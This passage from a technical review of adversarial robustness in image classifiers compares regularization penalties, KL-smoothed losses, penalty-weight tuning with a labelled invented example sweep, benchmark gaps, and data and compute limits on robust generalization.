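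The certificate does not depend on the number of weights, which is an advantage for large networks, but $m$ depends on the dimension of the data. Training at 10/255 against an attacker limited to 8/255 leaves a margin of at most 2/255. Covering all possible CIFAR-10 images takes at least $10^{5543}$ $\ell_\infty$ balls of that radius, and $rn$ would have to be even larger. The certificate would probably be unattainable even for a much smaller set of realistic images.

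Their experiments on robust overfitting do not meet the conditions. They use $\alpha = 0$ and a radius of 8/255 for both training and testing. The proof needs a positive $\alpha$ because, if the true distribution is continuous, its KL divergence from a finite sample is infinite unless the sample points can first move a little.

### How the HR loss performs

These are robust test errors for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs, measured with 10-step PGD.

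| Method | Final error | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Adversarial training | 53.9% | 46.8% |
| TRADES | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| HR loss | 49.6% | 47.8% |

The HR loss removed most of the overfitting, and the robust test loss fell throughout training. But the final error with the HR loss was 2.7 points higher than with early stopping. Bennouna and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the curve is steep around the best checkpoint, so early stopping may be unreliable on smaller datasets. That's possible, though on CIFAR-10 a validation set of 1,000 images was enough to find a nearly optimal checkpoint.

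Another experiment combined different problems and averaged the error over ten runs. The attack had an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1, about a fifth of the usual radius.

| Method | All data | A quarter of the data | A quarter, with 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR loss | 18.5% | 33.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial training | 20.2% | 33.8% | 40.6% |
| TRADES | 32.8% | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Ordinary training | 35.4% | 43.9% | 52.2% |

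The HR loss came first in every column, but its settings were chosen from 64 combinations, compared with four for adversarial training. Those 64 include plain adversarial training, so the HR loss could hardly do much worse. The middle column is the best test of sampling error and attack together, and the lead in it is only 0.8 points. The larger lead with flipped labels suggests that $\alpha$ contributed more than $r$. In a run with all three problems, the HR training loss stayed above the attacked test loss with high probability, unlike the training losses of the other methods plotted. This is encouraging evidence about the HR loss, but the theorem does not explain it at this sample size.

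### Smoothing the inner maximum

Wang and colleagues use KL divergence for a different purpose. Their attacker does not reweight examples, but spreads each one over the points within $\epsilon$ of it and pays a price $\kappa$ per unit of divergence from an even spread. The best response gives each point a density proportional to $e^{\ell/\kappa}$, and the loss becomes

$$\kappa \ln \mathbb{E}_u\, e^{\ell(x + u)/\kappa},$$

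where $u$ is a random change drawn evenly from the perturbation budget. Suppose the loss is 1 on a quarter of the budget and 0 on the rest. The smoothed loss is 0.26 at $\kappa = 10$, 0.36 at $\kappa = 1$, 0.86 at $\kappa = 0.1$ and 0.99 at $\kappa = 0.01$. It moves from the average loss to the maximum as $\kappa$ falls, and never exceeds the maximum.

The smoothed loss is computationally attractive because it can be estimated from random samples, without searching for the maximum loss. Wang and colleagues also prove convergence rates, which heuristic attacks lack. Because the logarithm of an average over a few samples is too low on average, they vary the number of samples at random, up to 128 per input, and weight the results so that the expected gradient is the same as if they always used 128. This takes only about four samples per input on average.

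As $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ both go to zero, the smoothed loss approaches the clean loss plus a penalty that depends on their ratio. For a smooth loss, the penalties are as follows, where $g$ is the loss's input gradient and $b$ is a random point in the unit ball.

| Ratio $\epsilon/\kappa$ | Penalty, averaged over training examples |
|---|---|
| Goes to infinity | $\epsilon\|g\|_*$, the gradient-norm penalty |
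| Goes to a constant $c$ | $(\epsilon/c)\ln \mathbb{E}_b\, e^{c\,g\cdot b}$ |
| Goes to zero | $(\epsilon^2/2\kappa)\,\mathrm{Var}_b(g \cdot b)$, the variance of the slope over random changes |

The middle row interpolates between the other two, and Wang and colleagues cite this when they set $\epsilon = 0.45$ and $\kappa = 0.9$ in their image experiments. But in high dimensions, a ratio $\epsilon/\kappa$ of one half can be very close to the bottom row. For a 784-pixel image with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.45 and a gradient of size 0.01 at every pixel, the worst attack raises the loss, to first order, by $0.45 \times 7.84 = 3.53$. The smoothed loss rises by 0.003, because random changes to many pixels nearly cancel out. Reaching half the worst case would require a $\kappa$ of about 0.001, and the average would then depend on rare points that 128 random samples would almost never include.

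The method nevertheless had lower error than ordinary training and two gradient-based forms of adversarial training on three MNIST-style datasets, under both random noise and PGD, especially at large perturbations. The theorem applies only to small radii, so it can't establish which penalty was at work at a radius of 0.45. Training on large random changes may account for much of the benefit.

Wang and colleagues also bound how much the smoothed loss can rise on new data. For linear classifiers, up to constants and logarithms, the main term is

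$$\frac{\Lambda\sqrt d\,(B + \sqrt d\,\epsilon)}{\gamma\sqrt n},$$

where $\Lambda$ bounds the norm of the weights, $B$ the Euclidean length of an input, and $\gamma$ is the margin. They describe the extra dimension factor in their bounds as relatively small. For CIFAR-10, though, $\sqrt d$ is 55, and with $\Lambda = \gamma = 1$ and typical pixel values the expression is about 7, for a loss that cannot exceed 1. More data would shrink it, but it would still bound only the smoothed loss, which can be far below the robust loss.

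## Setting the penalty weight and judging the result

None of the bounds behind these penalties is tight enough to set the penalty weight in advance. The Jacobian penalty worked at no more than a fifth of the strength its derivation suggested, and the best coefficient for the trace penalty varied by a factor of 1,000 between settings. The weight therefore has to be tuned by experiment, which can easily be done in a way that selects the wrong model.

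### A procedure for choosing the weight

1. Train a baseline without the penalty and keep the checkpoint with the lowest robust validation loss. Use the same stopping rule in every later run. Otherwise a penalty that only delays robust overfitting will look impressive beside a baseline trained to the end.
2. Add one penalty and change nothing else. If another setting needs retuning, such as the learning rate, give the baseline the same number of attempts.
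3. Find a sensible scale. Measure the penalty on the baseline and divide the baseline's robust generalization gap by it. If the gap is 0.40 and the penalty averages 0.5, start near 0.8. Then try weights a factor of ten apart, covering about two orders of magnitude on each side. If the best weight is at the end of the range, extend the range.
4. Pick the weight with the lowest robust validation loss, then try a few values between its neighbours.
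5. Train the chosen model and the baseline again with new random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data.
6. Attack the finalists' validation images with something stronger than the attack used in the sweep. If the ranking holds, run AutoAttack on the test set once, along with any attack that targets the penalty's likely weakness.

The penalised training loss cannot replace validation loss in step 4, because its definition changes with the weight.

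Robust validation loss can also mislead, because cross-entropy can be lower for a model that is more cautious but no more accurate. Suppose two models each classify half of the attacked images correctly. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.05 when it is wrong, so its robust loss is 1.55. The second gives 0.7 and 0.2, so its robust loss is 0.98, which is 0.57 lower at the same accuracy. Penalties on changes in prediction tend to produce such caution, so it helps to record robust accuracy as well. If the loss falls and accuracy does not move, the penalty has mostly changed the model's confidence. Rescaling each model's scores by one constant, fitted on separate validation images, removes much of the difference in loss.

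### A worked sweep

The figures below are invented. Every model is an early-stopped classifier with ten classes.

| Penalty weight | Clean training loss | Robust training loss | Robust validation loss | Robust generalization gap | Robust validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 50.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 50.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 1.34 | 0.36 | 51.2% |
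| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 52.4% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.48 | 0.16 | 48.0% |
| 100 | 2.10 | 2.16 | 2.18 | 0.02 | 21.0% |

The model with a penalty weight of 100 has the smallest gap, but it has learned very little. Its losses are close to 2.303, the loss of a constant predictor. The model with a weight of 1 has the lowest robust validation loss, though its gap is more than ten times as large.

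Any change in robust validation loss is the sum of the changes in robust training loss and the gap. Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 1 reduces the gap by 0.11 and leaves robust training loss unchanged, so robust validation loss also falls by 0.11. Raising the weight from 0 to 10 reduces the gap by 0.24 but increases robust training loss by 0.32, so robust validation loss rises by 0.08. The total gap also falls steadily, from 1.00 to 0.08, so choosing the weight with the smallest total gap would also pick the useless model.

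Suppose that weights of 0.3 and 3 both give a validation loss of 1.30. A difference of 0.01 is too small to matter, so 1 will do. The winning run in a sweep is partly lucky, though, and its own score should not count as evidence. Five new seeds might give these robust validation losses:

| Seed | Baseline | Weight of 1 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.34 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
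| 3 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 1.30 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.31 | 0.09 |

The average improvement is 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.008. This is slightly smaller than the 0.11 in the sweep, as expected, because selecting the best result tends to overstate the improvement. The standard error covers only variation between training runs, because all ten models are evaluated on the same validation images. The procedure takes 18 adversarial training runs, with six for the sweep, two for the refinement and ten for the seeds.

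### Signs that a smaller gap is misleading

The same problems occur in real benchmarks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods using 229 models on seven datasets. It focuses mainly on robustness to random perturbations but also reports the robust generalization gap in accuracy under 20-step PGD. These are its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Adding the gap to the test accuracy gives the training accuracy.

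| Method | Clean test | PGD, training | PGD, test | Gap in points | AutoAttack, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.85% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00 | 0.00% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 34.58% | 33.45% | 1.13 | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 83.83% | 74.48% | 49.46% | 25.02 | 46.34% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 69.27% | 53.15% | 16.12 | 48.99% |
| MART | 82.26% | 71.24% | 53.84% | 17.40 | 46.94% |
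| Clean logit pairing | 81.47% | 68.66% | 53.34% | 15.32 | 49.05% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 73.98% | 62.52% | 54.08% | 8.44 | 48.41% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 63.00% | 48.43% | 14.57 | 44.77% |

CVaR (conditional value at risk) trains on the highest losses among random perturbations. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty on the squared distance between the clean and attacked predictions to the robust loss, and clean logit pairing adds the same penalty to the clean loss. KL-PGD finds its perturbations the same way as TRADES but trains only on their cross-entropy.

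Ordinary training has no gap because the model isn't robust even on the training data. KL-PGD's gap is 10.5 points smaller than that of plain adversarial training, but only because it fits the training data worse. Its accuracy under attack is 11.5 points lower on the training set and 1.0 point lower on the test set. TRADES does better, since 3.7 points of its 8.9-point reduction come from higher test accuracy under attack. For adversarial logit pairing, higher test accuracy under attack accounts for 4.6 points of a 16.6-point reduction.

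Zhang and colleagues explain the smaller gaps with a stability bound, in which penalised objectives can be smoother. One constant in the bound, which limits how fast the objective changes with the network's weights, is

$$2a + 2w\left(b\epsilon\nu + 3a\nu^2\right),$$

where $w$ is the penalty weight, $\nu$ is the largest change in the predicted probabilities under attack, $a$ limits how fast the network's outputs change with its weights, and $b$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. With $a = 1$, $b\epsilon = 0.1$ and $w = 5$, the constant is 2.4 if $\nu = 0.1$ and 10 if $\nu = 0.5$, compared with 2 without a penalty. Another term in the bound can fall below its unpenalised value when $\nu$ is small. A heavy penalty that fails to steady the predictions therefore makes the bound worse, which fits their warning about badly chosen weights. However, they define $\nu$ as a maximum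 over all permitted weights, so training does not strictly reduce it. The theory also says nothing about how much of a smaller gap comes from a worse fit.

A small robust generalization gap can be misleading when gradients are masked. CVaR's gap under PGD was only about one point, but its robust accuracy fell from 41.79% against 10-step PGD to 33.45% against 20-step PGD and zero under AutoAttack.

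Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse modifies the features of a network that has already been adversarially trained. On RobustBench, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%. A tailored attack, which replaced the added operation with a differentiable approximation, then cut this to 73.10%, 0.6 points below the unmodified network. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where the unmodified network scored 42.66% and RobustBench lists the modified one at 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the tailored attack.

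A loss of clean accuracy is easier to see but harder to judge. Compared with adversarial training, adversarial logit pairing gained 2.1 points under AutoAttack and lost 9.9 points of clean accuracy, while clean logit pairing gained 2.7 points and lost only 2.4. Such comparisons need a fixed architecture, so *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much clean accuracy 98 robust CIFAR-10 models lose, looks up the accuracy each model's architecture reaches with ordinary training.

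| Failure | Signs | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | Robust training and validation losses rise together with the weight; predictions drift towards one class or equal probabilities | Lower the weight, or increase it gradually during training |
| Gap smaller only because training loss is higher | The gap narrows but robust validation loss stays level or rises | Compare the changes in the two losses before looking at the gap |
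| Masked gradients | PGD results improve but AutoAttack results do not; accuracy drops sharply with more steps or a different attack loss | Add gradient-free and tailored attacks |
| Lost clean accuracy | Clean validation loss rises and robust validation loss barely falls | Set the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy before the sweep |

### Which measures track the gap

A measure computed on the training set could save much of this work if it reliably predicted the gap. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues tested 17 such measures on 1,344 CIFAR-10 models. They varied the architecture, training method, number of attack steps and batch size, and trained with and without adversarial weight perturbation, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. If ordinary training, which runs no attack, counts once for both step settings, these choices give exactly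 1,344 combinations, 192 of them without adversarial training. The gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points under 10-step PGD. Some models reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but none exceeded 65% on test images.

They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The table shows the correlations over all the models for measures related to the penalties in earlier sections.

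| Measure on the training data | Correlation with the gap | Correlation with robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training loss | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| KL divergence between clean and attacked predictions | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Norm of the loss's input gradient | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Rise in loss under adversarial weight perturbation | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Product of spectral norms (log) | −0.13 | −0.15 |
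| Product of Frobenius norms (log) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A correlation of −0.78 means that in about 89% of pairs, the model with the lower robust training loss had the larger gap. Models with lower robust training loss also tended to be more robust on test data. Greater robustness on the training images leaves room for a larger gap, but some of that robustness usually carries over to new images. Test robustness was highest at robust training losses between 0.5 and 1.0. Below that range, the gap was larger and test robustness was lower, which is the usual pattern of robust overfitting.

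The KL divergence, which TRADES penalises, follows the same pattern. Models with a low divergence had larger gaps but higher robust test accuracy. Someone who judged such a penalty by the gap alone could therefore reject a useful one.

Kim and colleagues found that models with smaller input gradients generalised worse, which weakens the case for gradient penalties. Within groups of models with nearly equal robust training loss, the correlation between gradient norm and gap was still −0.35, the strongest of any measure. One likely reason is that a network that has memorised its training images is very confident about them, which makes its gradients there very small. Kim and colleagues suggest that the gradient norm could be a valuable regulariser, but the negative correlation is a reason not to simply minimise it. Correlations across finished models also can't show how training with a gradient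 penalty would change a given model.

Several findings changed with the training setup:

- Boundary thickness, a version of the margin that uses attacked images, had almost no correlation with the gap overall (−0.02). It was a good predictor among models trained with plain adversarial training. An earlier study that favoured it had compared only such models.
- Clean training loss had a correlation of −0.65 with the gap among early-stopped models. The reported average and spread imply about −0.03 among those trained to the end.
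- Sharpness, measured by adversarial weight perturbation, was nearly unrelated to the gap with early stopping. Without early stopping, among models with a robust training loss of at most 1.5, the reported figures imply a correlation of about −0.59, so flatter models had larger gaps.
- Among models with the same architecture, the correlation for the product of Frobenius norms rose from 0.18 to 0.37. For the product of spectral norms, which appears in several bounds, it was only 0.03.

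Another flatness measure, the largest weight change that leaves accuracy under attack almost intact, had a correlation of 0.59 with the gap. Much of that correlation came from the difference between robust and non-robust models. Among models with a robust training loss of at most 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.26.

Kim and colleagues also used linear regression to predict the gap, again using only models with a robust training loss of at most 1.5. Robust training loss explained 86% of the variation when paired with the least useful second measure, and 91% when paired with the input-gradient norm. Most measures therefore add little to the robust training loss, which adversarial training already computes. On more than 100 models from RobustBench, covering three datasets, the margin-based measures and the input-gradient norm remained reliable predictors. The main study used only residual networks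 and 10-step PGD, so masked gradients could have affected some of the figures.

### What a penalty cannot supply

A penalty changes which model training selects, but it adds no information about the data. Ludwig Schmidt, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that too little data can prevent robust generalization whatever the penalty. In their data model, two classes have opposite means, $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, in $d$ dimensions, and each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each mean has length about $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates are typically around 1 in size. If $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, one training example is enough to get clean error below 1%.

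For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, a robust error below 1% is possible with a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$, for radii up to 1/4 that are not too small. The lower bound nearly matches this. When the noise is proportional to $d^{1/4}$ and

$$n \le c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\ln d},$$

where $c$ is a constant, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$, which is close to guessing. The bound covers every architecture, loss and penalty. Ignoring the logarithm, four times as many pixels need twice as many examples.

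The proof considers what anyone could know about $\theta^*$ after seeing $n$ examples. The best estimate has coordinates of typical size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2 + n)}$. If every coordinate of the estimate is within the attack radius, the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. To anyone with only those $n$ examples, the two classes then look identical. The expected robust error is therefore at least

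$$\tfrac12\Pr\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2 + n}}\;\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon\right],$$

where $v$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers.

With $\sigma^2 = 20$, a radius of 0.9 and 3,072 dimensions (as in CIFAR-10), one example gives a clean error below 1%. But by the formula, no algorithm that has seen only one example can have an expected robust error below about 44%. A robust classifier does exist, because someone who knew the true mean could classify attacked inputs with an error of roughly 0.02%. Averaging about 90 examples would bring the robust error down to 1%.

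The result depends on the data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each attacked coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with a radius below 1, so a single example is then enough. Adding a similar thresholding layer to networks trained on the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The right architecture can therefore build in information about the data that a general-purpose penalty does not include.

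Their experiments with real images showed a similar need for data. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 47% robust test accuracy, then the best published figure. They suggested that the dataset might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

Li and Li identify a different limit, the size of the network. For some data distributions, a classifier that is robust on new data needs a number of parameters exponential in the input dimension, far more than one that memorises the training set needs. This holds even when the classes are more than two radii apart and a small network can classify clean inputs accurately. A penalty can't produce a classifier that the network is too small to represent. The theorem shows only that such distributions exist,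 and photographs may not be among them.

Li and Li also analyse how training reaches the memorising solution. In their synthetic data, one patch of each input contains the class signal and the others contain random noise. A two-layer convolutional network first learns part of the signal. The signal component then almost stops growing, and the network eventually fits the noise in each training example well enough to resist attacks on that example. In their simulation with 20 training examples, robust accuracy ended at 100% on the training data but 17.5% on the test data, while clean test accuracy was 98.5%.

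During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the steepest input gradient within the perturbation budget fell around training images and rose around test images. A gradient penalty on the training images would have measured only the decrease.

### Generated data, model size and compute

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a lot since 2018. The top RobustBench entry for an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a very large residual network that also trained on 300 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, the top RobustBench entry has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%, and it trained with 50 million synthetic images. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, still gives about 74% as the state of the art on CIFAR-10.

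The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. RobustBench lists the leading CIFAR-10 network as using no extra data, so its generator presumably learned from the standard 50,000 training photographs. For the sample-size theorem, the generator is then part of the learning algorithm, and the number of real examples has not changed. The rise from 47% to almost 74% suggests that the original dataset contained much more usable information than the methods of 2018 extracted. A generator adds plausible images between the training examples, where penalties on the training images have little direct effect.

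Model size has a less consistent effect. Li and Li trained a 34-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at four widths, and robust training accuracy rose from 64% at the narrowest to 99.6% at the widest. The robust generalization gap stayed large at first, then gradually narrowed as the network grew. On MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.3, their three smallest networks predicted the same class for every input.

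Comparisons between architectures show a weaker effect of size. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. A wide residual network with 56 million parameters had an AutoAttack accuracy of 44.13%, and a DenseNet with 1.1 million had 44.02%. Liu and colleagues use "robust generalization" to mean accuracy under several types of attack, including some not used in training, so their results don't measure the gap between training and test data. The results also don't show what happens when one design is made larger and trained on more data.

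Further gains in robust accuracy would take far more computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that training the current record-holding model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. A scaling law fitted in the same work levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, which would take around $10^{30}$ operations to reach. That is about a billion times as much computation for 16 more points, or an average of under two points for each tenfold increase.

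Generated data also helps networks whose robustness can be proved. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how fast their outputs can change as the input changes, which makes it possible to prove that no attack within the budget will succeed on a given input. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, generated images have raised certified accuracy by up to 8%, and in one study on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5%. According to the review, these gains are unlikely to continue indefinitely.

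Few studies compare penalties and extra data under matched conditions. Each before-and-after comparison in the table uses the same network, the same attack and an otherwise identical training recipe.

| Experiment | Change | Effect on robust accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, ResNet-18, PGD | $\ell_2$ penalty on weights | +0.3 |
| Rice and colleagues, ResNet-18, PGD | 500,000 extra images | +6.5 |
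| Jin and colleagues, ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Adversarial weight perturbation added to TRADES | +3.1 |
| LOAT, a million generated images, AutoAttack | LORE penalty added to TRADES | −0.8 |

The top two rows give the most direct comparison because both changes start from the same baseline. Both rows report the lowest error on the test set, which makes both results look better than they are, and the extra images were real photographs rather than generated ones. The $\ell_2$ penalty is also weak for a regulariser. Adversarial weight perturbation gained about half as much as the extra images did, though in a different experiment with a stronger attack.

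Penalties and extra data can work together, but their combined gain may be smaller than the sum of their separate gains, because extra data already reduces the overfitting that many penalties target. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that two methods aimed at robust overfitting reportedly gained robustness but lost clean accuracy when trained with synthetic images. The paper's own method, which adds a training signal from the diffusion model's internal representations, improved robustness without losing clean accuracy. The paper tested it on CIFAR-10 with zero to 50 million synthetic images.

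A penalty that keeps its benefit at scale could be valuable. At the average rate implied by the scaling law, gaining one point of robust accuracy takes about 3.6 times as much computation, whereas some penalties add almost nothing to training time. The multiple is probably lower near the current record, where accuracy is likely to rise faster with computation than it does further on. LORE and the trace penalty have had mixed results with generated data, so there is little reason to expect such a gain from existing penalties.
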